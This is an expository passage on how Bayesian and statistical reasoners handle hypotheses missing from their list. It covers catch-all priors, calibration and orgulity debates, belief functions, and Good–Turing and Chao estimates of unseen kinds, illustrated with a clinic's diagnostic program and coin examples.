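*Misspecification* means that the truth is not among the possibilities a model allows. Suppose a coin is fair, but a program considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.3 or with probability 0.6, and gives each a prior of 0.5. Each pair of one head and one tail has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the 0.6 hypothesis and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the 0.3 hypothesis, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.24/0.21, or about 1.14.

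| Tosses | Heads | Posterior of 0.6 | Posterior of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.9987 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 500 | almost exactly 1 | about 10<sup>−29</sup> |

After 1,000 tosses, the program assigns nearly all its probability to the false hypothesis that the coin has bias 0.6. A coin with that bias should land heads about 600 times, give or take 15, so 500 heads is extremely improbable under that hypothesis. The posterior doesn't show this because Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with one another.

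The posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)). The divergence is 0.020 for the bias of 0.6 and 0.087 for the bias of 0.3. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the posterior also concentrates near the closest available hypotheses in much richer models.

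Several hypotheses may be equally close to the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, but need not settle down within that set if it has more than one member. If a coin is fair but the only allowed biases are 0.4 and 0.6, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses there is about a 91 per cent chance that one of the biases has a posterior above 0.99. With enough further tosses, the posterior will come to favour the other bias, and later it will switch back.

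Biologists have met this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees from DNA. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes an analysis in which large amounts of data made a Bayesian method increasingly certain of an incorrect tree. This happens when the candidate trees are almost equally right or wrong. Using different priors for branch lengths reduced the problem.

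A misspecified model can still predict fairly well. A standard way to score a forecast is by its loss in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that on any sequence, a Bayesian mixture loses at most −log₂ w bits more than a listed hypothesis with prior w. In the first coin example this is 1 bit, so over 1,000 tosses with 500 heads the program loses at most 1,031 bits, against 1,000 for someone who knows that the coin is fair. That may be good enough for a weather forecast, but a doctor needs to know which disease the patient has. Further test results may only raise the program's probability for the listed disease that most resembles the real one.

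### The catch-all and its missing likelihood

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the stated hypotheses is true. The catch-all and the stated hypotheses together cover every logical possibility, so their probabilities can add up to 1 without ruling anything out. A program can store the catch-all like any other hypothesis, but its probability is hard to update, because Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if all the stated hypotheses were false.

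Suppose a small program gives influenza (H1) a prior of 0.6, measles (H2) 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. The patient's combination of test results has probability 0.01 under H1 and 0.001 under H2. If x is its probability under the catch-all, the posterior of the catch-all is

0.1x / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1x) = 0.1x / (0.0063 + 0.1x)

| Value chosen for x | Influenza | Measles | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
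| 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.94 |

Let x be the probability of these results given an unlisted disease. The results count in favour of an unlisted disease if x is above 0.007, the average likelihood for the listed diseases, and against it if x is lower. But x has no definite value, because the catch-all includes diseases that always produce these results and diseases that never do. To average over them, someone would have to give each a weight, including those that nobody has described. Setting x to 1 is no safer, because one can always invent a disease that would produce exactly the observed results, and with detailed enough evidence the catch-all would then be the most probable diagnosis for almost every patient.

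Evidence that is improbable under every listed hypothesis is not enough to show that the list is missing one. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10<sup>−30</sup>, and that is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people typically add a hypothesis when the evidence is very improbable under all the listed ones *and* other possible evidence would have been more probable.

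A program can get a definite likelihood by replacing the catch-all with a broad but precise hypothesis. In the coin example, it could give 0.45 each to the biases 0.3 and 0.6, and 0.1 to "the coin has some other fixed bias", with all values of that bias equally probable. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the new hypothesis is more than six million times as probable as a bias of 0.6, so the replacement works for a fair coin.

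Now suppose that a machine produces the tosses and that they strictly alternate between heads and tails. The count of heads is the same, so the program reaches the same conclusion. Its estimate of the bias centres on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.016 after 1,000 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. The estimate keeps getting more precise even though the machine involves no chance. The precise substitute for a catch-all, the family of all fixed biases, is just one more listed hypothesis. As Wenmackers and Romeijn note in a similar example, a true catch-all has to be larger than that family, so that someone can later give up the assumption that the bias is fixed or the tosses independent.

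### Leaving the catch-all without a number

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the catch-all has no definite likelihood and build their *open-minded Bayesianism* on that premise. Following Shimony, they also refuse to give the catch-all a definite prior. In their "vocal" version, the prior is τ, an unspecified number between 0 and 1, the likelihood is an unspecified function x, and both symbols stay in the calculation. Posteriors therefore have no numerical value, but the unknown terms cancel in the ratio of any two listed hypotheses' posteriors. This is why influenza is 20 times as probable as measles in every row of the table above.

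The "silent" version leaves out the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the list. Such a program would output "if this patient has one of the 40 diseases, the probability of influenza is 0.98". The number is the same as before, but the doctor can see the assumption behind it.

Their main example is a food inspector who assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of *Salmonella* infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 per cent chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. This result has probability 10<sup>−10</sup> for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If the two were equally probable beforehand, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless, given that it is one or the other. But even a careless kitchen would rarely produce five infected dishes out of five, so she starts to wonder whether the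 test strips are contaminated. She can then take that hypothesis out of the catch-all and give it a prior, while keeping the ratio between the two old priors.

The philosopher John Earman objected that repeatedly taking theories out of a catch-all leaves later ones with too small a prior to have a chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that a reserve with no fixed size cannot run low. This is fair, but, as they acknowledge, it leaves their reasoner with only conditional beliefs. A clinic deciding whether to pay for a test for unlisted diseases needs an unconditional probability, so it has to assign a value to τ, perhaps from its record of past surprises.

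*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another drawback of the proposal. An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the true one is guaranteed that its predictions will converge to those of the true hypothesis. Open-minded Bayesians in Wenmackers and Romeijn's sense lose this guarantee, even if someone eventually states the true hypothesis, because people could keep proposing new hypotheses designed to fit the past data perfectly. The paper describes a "forward-looking" version that restores a form of the guarantee. In practice, most of the support for a new hypothesis should come from data that its inventor had not seen.

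### A pattern that every predictor misses

Perhaps a large enough list would make a catch-all unnecessary. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument against this hope, aimed at Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal logic of induction. Sterkenburg presents a short version of it. A predictor sees a sequence of zeros and ones and, at each step, gives a probability for the next digit. We would like it to meet two conditions:

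- For every sequence that some computer program can generate, its predictions eventually converge on the correct digits.
- A computer can calculate its predictions.

No predictor meets both conditions. For any predictor that meets the second, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.5. A computer can generate this sequence because it can calculate each prediction before choosing the digit. The predictor never converges on the sequence, since it never gives the correct digit a probability above 0.5.

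The sequence that defeats a simple predictor can be very simple. Suppose a program initially assigns equal probability to all fixed biases. After k heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). For each toss, we choose the outcome to which the program assigns the lower probability, or heads if there is a tie. The first prediction for heads is 1/2, so we choose heads. The next is 2/3, so we choose tails. The next two are 2/4 and 3/5, so we choose heads and then tails. The result is the alternating sequence of the machine above. Adding "the tosses alternate" to the list of hypotheses lets the program learn this pattern, but another sequence defeats the enlarged program.

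A mixture of *all* computable hypotheses, each with a positive prior, does meet the first condition, but no computer can calculate it because no program can list exactly the computable hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin tried to avoid the problem by widening the class to include hypotheses that a computer can only approximate from below, and whose probabilities for the possible continuations of a sequence may add up to less than the probability of the sequence itself. This wider class contains a universal mixture, but the mixture's predictions are ratios of two such approximations, and Sterkenburg shows that a computer cannot approximate these ratios from below. Anyone who uses the method has to decide when to stop approximating. If a program makes that decision, Putnam's argument applies to the resulting predictor.

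Sterkenburg regards the missing probability in these hypotheses mainly as a technical device. Some authors have interpreted it as the chance that the sequence, or even the universe, will end, but Sterkenburg points out that one could encode such an event in the sequence itself. The missing probability is not a reserve for hypotheses that nobody has stated.

Putnam also wanted a language rich enough to state scientific hypotheses. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this requirement conflicts with computability in another way. A probability function that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 could be used to define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so no formula of arithmetic can define the function, and no computer can calculate it. Mercier and colleagues weaken the condition on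 the function so that it depends on what is provable instead of what is true. Arithmetic can then define suitable probabilities, but a computer still cannot calculate them. This is compatible with the algorithm of Garrabrant and his coauthors, because a computer can calculate the algorithm's probabilities for each day but not their limits.

Putnam's argument allows a predictor to represent some of its own limits. A program that contains its own code could compute the sequence that defeats it, and so represent a specific gap in its list of hypotheses. But if it adds that sequence to the list, it becomes a different predictor, and a different sequence defeats it.

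### Certainty about one's own calibration

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, in the long run, about 30 per cent of the events it gives a probability of 0.3 occur, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian who learns the outcome of each event before forecasting the next expects to be well calibrated. Oakes (1985) restates this to mean that the forecaster's initial prior gives calibration a probability of 1.

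A forecaster that gives rain a probability of 0.3 expects an average error of zero, because it expects its forecast to be too low by 0.7 in 30 per cent of cases and too high by 0.3 in the other 70 per cent. According to the same prior, the average error over many days tends to zero with probability 1. The same is true of any infinite set of days if the forecaster selects each day before seeing its outcome, such as the days on which it said 0.3.

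The coin program with the biases 0.3 and 0.6 assigns probability 1 in advance to its forecasts matching the frequencies. If the coin is fair, the program soon forecasts heads with a probability of about 0.6 on every toss, and its forecasts stay wrong by about 0.1. However long this continues, it can only attribute the mismatch to an unlucky run. A sensible person with that record would suspect the method, but a coherent Bayesian gives that possibility zero probability. Dawid writes of his theorem's "destructive implications for the theory of coherence".

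Adding doubt to the model does not remove the problem. The program could give its two-bias model a probability of 0.9 and some rival model 0.1, but the combination is another Bayesian forecaster, which also assigns probability 1 to being well calibrated. Oakes shows that no prior can be "self-calibrating", meaning well calibrated whatever happens. Putnam's construction shows why when it is applied to rain instead of digits. If it rained whenever the forecast probability of rain was below 0.5 and stayed dry otherwise, the forecaster could not be well calibrated, because it would always rain on the days with a low forecast.

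A program's own probabilities are no evidence that it is well calibrated, because the probabilities of any coherent program would support that claim. The evidence has to come from someone outside the model comparing the program's forecasts with outcomes.

### Bayesian orgulity

Belot (2013) makes a related charge in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). By a standard theorem, a Bayesian who watches an endless sequence of tosses is certain, for any given hypothesis about the whole sequence, that its posterior will converge to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Belot argues that this forces a kind of arrogance on the Bayesian, because the posterior does not converge to the truth on many sequences.

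A program estimates the probability of the hypothesis that a coin lands only tails from some toss onwards. It gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and divides the other 1/2 among coins that are fair before toss s and land only tails from toss s on, with a fraction 2<sup>−s</sup> of that half going to each s. Suppose the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads once, tails 8 times, heads once, tails 26 times, and so on, with each run of tails twice as long as the whole sequence before it. The hypothesis is false because heads keep coming back. Its posterior probability is about 0.0001 after the third head, but 0.9998 after the next 26 tails. It keeps swinging like this for ever, although the program gave probability 0 to any such failure to converge.

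These failures are common in a topological sense. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite beginning can be extended to a longer one that no sequence in the set starts with. A set is *meager*, or topologically small, if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. For a prior like this one, the sequences on which the program succeeds form a meager set, even though the program assigns that set probability 1.

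Whether this is a problem depends on how topological size relates to probability. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that the sequences in which half the tosses land heads in the long run also form a meager set, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. If we could never give probability 1 to a meager set, we could not believe that a coin is fair. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, 2018) argues on similar grounds that Belot's conditions are self-defeating. It proposes judging modesty by whether people with rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can settle their disputes.

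Nielsen and Stewart think that these critics attack the wrong premise, namely that everyone *must* give failure a positive probability. They read Belot as saying only that reasonable people *may* do so, and that Bayesianism forbids it. The weaker premise is harder to reject, although they too are sympathetic to the view that topology has no bearing on the matter.

Adam Elga replied in 2016 by giving up *countable additivity*, the axiom that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up even when there are countably infinitely many events. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had already questioned the axiom with a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number. In a fair lottery, every ticket has the same probability, and the axiom requires these probabilities to sum to 1. Any positive value would make the sum infinite, and 0 would make it 0, so the axiom rules out a fair lottery.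 If additivity only has to hold for finite collections, each ticket can have probability 0. The convergence theorem then no longer applies to every Bayesian, and a Bayesian can consistently give a positive probability to its own failure to converge.

Critics complained that Elga's example is modest about only one hypothesis. Nielsen and Stewart answer them by proving that for any ordinary prior, there is a finitely additive one that gives the same probability to every event a finite number of tosses can settle, and probability 1 to every set whose complement is meager. This answers Belot on his own terms. For someone building a system, it also makes the dispute look less urgent, because the modesty concerns only the infinite long run, and the modest system and the arrogant one make the same predictions about any finite number of tosses.

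### Replacing the single number

Brian Weatherson's reply to Belot, *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (2015), recommends using imprecise probabilities, which does change what a program reports. An imprecise reasoner has a *set* of probability functions, often called a credal set, and reports the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives. In the example with influenza, measles and a catch-all with prior 0.1, letting x take every value from 0 to 1 gives a posterior between 0 and 0.94 for the catch-all and between 0.06 and 0.95 for influenza. As with the open-world probabilistic databases, such a wide range is little help until someone can justify a cap. Capping x at 0.05 narrows the range for influenza to between 0.53 and 0.95.

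If the catch-all's prior, as well as its likelihood, can take any value between 0 and 1, its posterior can too, and no evidence can narrow that range. An imprecise model also still needs a catch-all, because every probability function over the 40 diseases alone implies that the patient has one of them.

*Belief functions*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, give weight to sets of hypotheses as well as to single ones. A doctor who sees a rash might put weight 0.7 on the set {measles, scarlet fever} and leave 0.3 on the whole list of hypotheses, without dividing either amount among the members. To combine two independent sources, one multiplies each weight from the first by each weight from the second and assigns the product to the set of hypotheses that the two sets share. If they share none, the product goes to the empty set. Dempster's rule then discards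 the weight on the empty set and scales up the rest. Philippe Smets, in his *transferable belief model* of the 1990s, let the weight stay there and took it to mean that the truth may be none of the listed hypotheses.

An example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows the difference. One doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and concussion 0.01, while another gives a brain tumour 0.99 and concussion 0.01. They agree only on concussion, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 goes to the empty set. Dempster's rule makes concussion certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Smets's version keeps the 0.9999 there as a warning that something is wrong.

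A mistaken doctor or a swapped sample produces the same conflict as an unlisted disease, so the warning does not show which of these has occurred. A new virus that closely resembles influenza may produce no conflict. The weight on the empty set also never decreases as sources accumulate. If ten tests each put 0.95 on measles and 0.05 on scarlet fever, 0.40 of the weight ends up on "none of the listed", although all the tests favour measles. Putting the 0.05 on the whole list instead avoids this, so the result depends heavily on how the designer expresses ordinary doubt. Choosing an action in Smets's model requires converting the weights into ordinary probabilities over the listed hypotheses. This conversion removes the weight on the empty set, so the program has to check that weight first.

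Belief functions don't always include Smets's reserve. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, describes a neural network that predicts a belief function over sets of classes and measures epistemic uncertainty by the width of the resulting credal set. Ten classes give 1,013 possible sets, excluding the single classes and the empty set, and the network uses a selection of these. It can therefore spread belief across many classes, but it has no set that represents "none of the ten".

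*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of posts in 2020, addresses learners whose list of hypotheses cannot contain a full description of the world. A hypothesis can be a partial description, represented by the set of all probability distributions that fit it. The learner chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case that the hypothesis allows. For example, the hypothesis "every second toss is tails" leaves the other tosses unspecified. If a learner accepts this hypothesis and can bet at even odds, it bets on tails at every second toss and declines the other bets. This works on the alternating machine, even though the learner cannot predict the odd-numbered tosses.

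The truth then only has to satisfy one of the learner's hypotheses, which is a much weaker condition than being one of them. But the world may still satisfy none of the hypotheses on the learner's list. Worst-case reasoning also makes it important to have some information about everything that affects the outcome. A diagnostic program with no information about unlisted diseases would have to assume, for each treatment, that the patient has whatever disease makes that treatment most harmful.

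### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When a model gives a very small probability, a rough allowance for its own failure may be enough. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is only the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

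P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The last term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The assumed rate of flaws is not high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription. In hospitals, around 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose.

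To estimate P(A), they divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.999 and the model, given the theory, with probability 0.99. The calculation has ten steps, each with a one in a thousand chance of a mistake, so it is correct with probability 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.99. The probability that all three are sound is then 0.979, which leaves about a 2 per cent chance of a flaw. With the same one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw, the total probability of catastrophe rises to about 1 in 50,000.

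Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The correction can be enormous for such tiny probabilities, though it is negligible for moderate ones, where it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the total would be 10<sup>−12</sup>, which is still tiny but comes almost entirely from the possibility of a flaw.

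Adding an independent argument reduces the probability that must be reserved for error. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000. But if every argument relies on the same theory, and that theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 10,000, however many there are.

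P(X | ¬A) is hard to estimate for the same reason as the likelihood of the catch-all, since an argument can fail in ways that nobody has thought of, but a crude figure is often good enough. For example, the program might put the chance of malaria at one in a million for the patient with airport malaria because she has not travelled. If the rule about travel fails for 1 patient in 10,000, and a tenth of those patients have malaria, the chance is at least 1 in 100,000. A clinic that knows how often its rules fail can stop the program from ruling out a disease with more confidence than that failure rate justifies.

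## Estimating how much has not been seen

The clinic could use its own records to set a prior for the catch-all. Suppose it has logged the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed for each of its last 2,000 patients, whether or not the disease was on the program's list of 40. If 50 of these patients had a disease that was not on the list, about 2.5 per cent of similar future patients probably will too.

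If the developers add every disease in the log to the program, the same count gives 0 per cent, because none of the 2,000 patients now has an unlisted disease. However, the next patient may well have a disease that is new to the log. The clinic now needs the *missing mass*, the total probability of the kinds that have not yet appeared in a sample. It can estimate this number without describing any of the missing diseases.

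### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the log contains 100 different diagnoses, of which 30 appear exactly once, 10 twice, 6 three times, 4 four times and the other 50 more often. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate that he credited to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the sample size and f₁ is the number of *singletons*, the kinds that appear exactly once. For the clinic this gives 30/2,000, or 1.5 per cent.

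*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) describes the method as a leave-one-out estimate. Here, that means removing each patient from the log in turn and checking whether her disease appears among the other 1,999. It does not appear for 30 patients, the ones with the singleton diagnoses. The estimated chance that a log of 1,999 patients lacks the next patient's disease is therefore 30 in 2,000.

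If patients are independent and disease i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of singletons is the sum over all diseases of n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)<sup>n−1</sup>. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)<sup>n−1</sup>. This is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 patients, because disease i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)<sup>n−1</sup> and contributes pᵢ if it is. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average for n patients, but by no more than 1/n, which is 0.05 percentage points here. The argument makes no assumptions about how many diseases exist or how common they are.

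*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the mean squared error as approximately

(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

where f₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. The clinic's figures give a typical error of about 0.35 percentage points. For the least favourable distribution of diseases the typical error would be about 1.8 points, and no other estimator could bring that worst case below about 1.1.

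A guarantee that holds for every distribution is much weaker. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, derive a confidence interval for the missing mass. Chung, Mortensen and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results*, use a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − ε,

missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/ε)/n)

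The true figure rarely exceeds the estimate by more than a certain margin. This margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many patients. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin for 2,000 patients is 21 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at 22 per cent. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 850,000 patients. The clinic can reasonably report 1.5 per cent with its typical error, but should not call the result a guarantee.

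*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same count of singletons to facts in training data to derive a lower limit on certain errors.

### Events that have never happened

A different calculation applies to an event that someone has already named. Suppose none of the 2,000 patients had a dangerous reaction to a particular blood test. If the reaction has probability p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)<sup>2000</sup>. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0015, so the clinic can say with 95 per cent confidence that the reaction's probability is at most 0.15 per cent. For n patients the limit is about 3/n, because e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

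The rule does not apply to "any disease that is not in the log". The log determines which diseases qualify, so the count for that event is zero whatever its true probability. There might be 450 unseen diseases, each affecting one patient in 30,000. The frequency of each is far below the rule's limit, but together they affect 1.5 per cent of patients.

### How many kinds are missing

The missing mass doesn't reveal whether the clinic lacks five diseases or five thousand. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a lower bound in 1984, and *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) is one of many later papers on her method. If f₀ is the number of kinds that have not appeared, her bound is

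f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

With 30 diagnoses seen once and 10 seen twice, this is 900/20, or at least 45 unseen diseases.

The formula follows from assuming that all the rare diseases are equally common and that each appears λ times on average in a log of this size. The number of appearances then follows a Poisson distribution, so the number of diseases that appear once is λ times the number that never appear, and the number that appear twice is λ/2 times the number that appear once. The second ratio is 10/30, so λ is 2/3, and the number that never appear is 30 divided by 2/3, or 45. If some of the diseases are rarer than others, more of them will be missing for the same values of f₁ and f₂, so 45 is a lower bound. Because f₁ and f₂ vary from one sample to another, the bound is an estimate.

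The data do not give a matching upper bound. If there were another 10,000 diseases that each affect one patient in a billion, there would be about a 98 per cent chance that none of them would appear in the log. Chung and colleagues quote Good's view that one can usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound" to the number of species.

### How far ahead the estimates reach

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) places this question between two extremes. If the second trip catches a single butterfly, the problem is to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the butterfly belongs to a new species, and if the trip never ends, the problem is to estimate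 the total number of species.

Good and Toulmin, in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, answer Corbet's question for trips in between. If a further sample is r times as large as the first, the expected number of new kinds is approximately

r f₁ − r² f₂ + r³ f₃ − r⁴ f₄ + …

This follows from the same Poisson model. A disease with an average of λ appearances is missing from the log but present in the further sample with probability e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 − e<sup>−rλ</sup>). When the second factor is expanded in powers of r and the result is summed over all diseases, the coefficient of r is the expected number of diseases that appear once in the log, the coefficient of r<sup>2</sup> is minus the expected number that appear twice, and so on with alternating signs. For 1,000 more patients, r is 1/2 and the clinic should expect about 13 new diagnoses (15 − 2.5 + 0.75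 − 0.25). Such a forecast can help in deciding whether more sampling is worthwhile, and software testers can use similar ones to decide when to stop testing.

The most famous application is to Shakespeare. Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, counted 31,534 different words in his works, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. According to Futility Closet's *What Needs More Words?* (2019), the works contain 884,647 words in all, and any distinct string of letters counts as a different word. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore 1.6 per cent. Efron and Thisted estimated that an equally large body of newly discovered work would contain about 11,460 new words, with an expected error of less than 150. They also concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used. Chao's formula, which needs only the first two counts, gives a lower bound of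 about 23,800 for the number of unused words.

The forecast becomes unreliable once r exceeds 1. For 6,000 more patients, r is 3 and the clinic's series begins 90 − 90 + 162 − 324, which is useless as a forecast. Good and Toulmin partly overcame this by summing the series differently, which worked up to a combined sample about five times the original. In 2016 Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu found the limit of such methods. Eriksson explains that their smoothed estimators work for values of r up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method can do better in general. The logarithm grows slowly, so the largest usable r for a record of two million patients would be only about double that for a record of 2,000.

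Within that range, accuracy also requires more data as r grows. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) studies the best possible rates at which the error can shrink as data is added. By Eriksson's account, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the worst-case error relative to the size of the further sample takes four times as much data when r is 1, 16 times when r is 3, and 256 times when r is 7.

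Going further requires an assumption about the kinds that are still missing. A common one is that their frequencies follow a power law. For that case, Eriksson recommends estimating the expected number of new kinds as S[(1 + r)<sup>α</sup> − 1], where S is the number of kinds seen so far and α = f₁/S. The clinic has α = 0.3, so 18,000 more patients should bring about 100 new diagnoses, more than twice Chao's lower bound. But this forecast depends on diseases too rare to have appeared in the log, and no one can tell from the log whether they follow the same law.

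### Correcting a database total

Chung and colleagues estimate how much missing records distort a total. They asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to name US technology companies and say how many people each employed. Adding up the employee counts gives too low a total because the workers missed some companies. As more workers repeat the same names, fewer companies are likely to be missing.

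The simplest correction multiplies the estimated number of missing companies by the average size of the known ones. If the known companies average 2,000 employees and 40 companies seem to be missing, it adds 80,000. But workers tend to think of large companies first, so the missing ones are probably smaller than average, and in the experiment this correction made the total much too high. Dividing the companies into groups by size, and estimating the missing number and average separately in each group, worked better. After 500 answers, which cost about $50, this method gave an estimate of 4,053,160 employees. The Pew Research Center figure used for comparison was 3,951,730, about 2.5 per cent lower.

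They recommend using such estimates only when the sample appears to cover at least 40 per cent of the total probability. This correction is calculated from the data, whereas someone has to choose the caps on open-world databases. It still assumes that a missing company's value is similar to those of the known companies in its size group.

### Arguing from past surprises

Some gaps leave no records to count. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories. According to Votsis's review of the book, these alternatives were about as well supported by the evidence of the time as the accepted theories. In 1850, for example, physicists did not consider general relativity as an alternative to Newton's theory of gravity, although nearly all their observations fitted both. Stanford infers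 that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too. According to *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he attributes such failures to the limits of human minds, which would apply equally to present scientists.

This is evidence for a general gap, but it does not provide a rate. A historian who collects overlooked theories has no list of the occasions on which scientists looked for alternatives and had already found all the serious ones. The clinic's log does include the equivalent cases, the patients with common diseases. It is also unclear which overlooked theories to count. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* objects that nobody has defined precisely which unconceived alternatives are relevant.

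A defender of current science can also say that past science is a poor sample of present science, because there are now far more scientists, with better instruments and more ways to criticise one another. Mizrahi (2016), in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, argues that philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their positions, so an induction like Stanford's would also count against philosophical positions, including the scepticism about scientific theories that Stanford's argument supports.

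These objections matter most for the conclusion that we should not believe our best theories. A builder checking whether a list of diseases is complete needs only the much weaker conclusion that it probably isn't, and the frequent discovery of new diseases supports that well.

Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, apply the same kind of argument to a single decision maker. In their formal model, each player in a game sees only part of the full game and treats that part as complete. They prove that such a player can never believe, by deduction within the model, that there is something of which she is unaware. She can still reach this conclusion by induction in two ways:

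- *From her own past.* A claim has inductive support if she believes that it was true at some earlier time and does not believe that it was ever false. If she has since become aware of something new, "there is something of which I am unaware" meets this condition.
- *From other players.* If she can see that every other player is unaware of something, the same is probably true of her.

The first rule is very easy to satisfy. Grant and Quiggin's proof relies on a player never being able to know that the claim was false, so one surprise is enough to support it permanently. A clinic that found one unlisted disease 20 years ago would have as much support for the claim as one that found ten last month. Good–Turing distinguishes the two cases because a long run of familiar diagnoses enlarges the sample without adding singletons.

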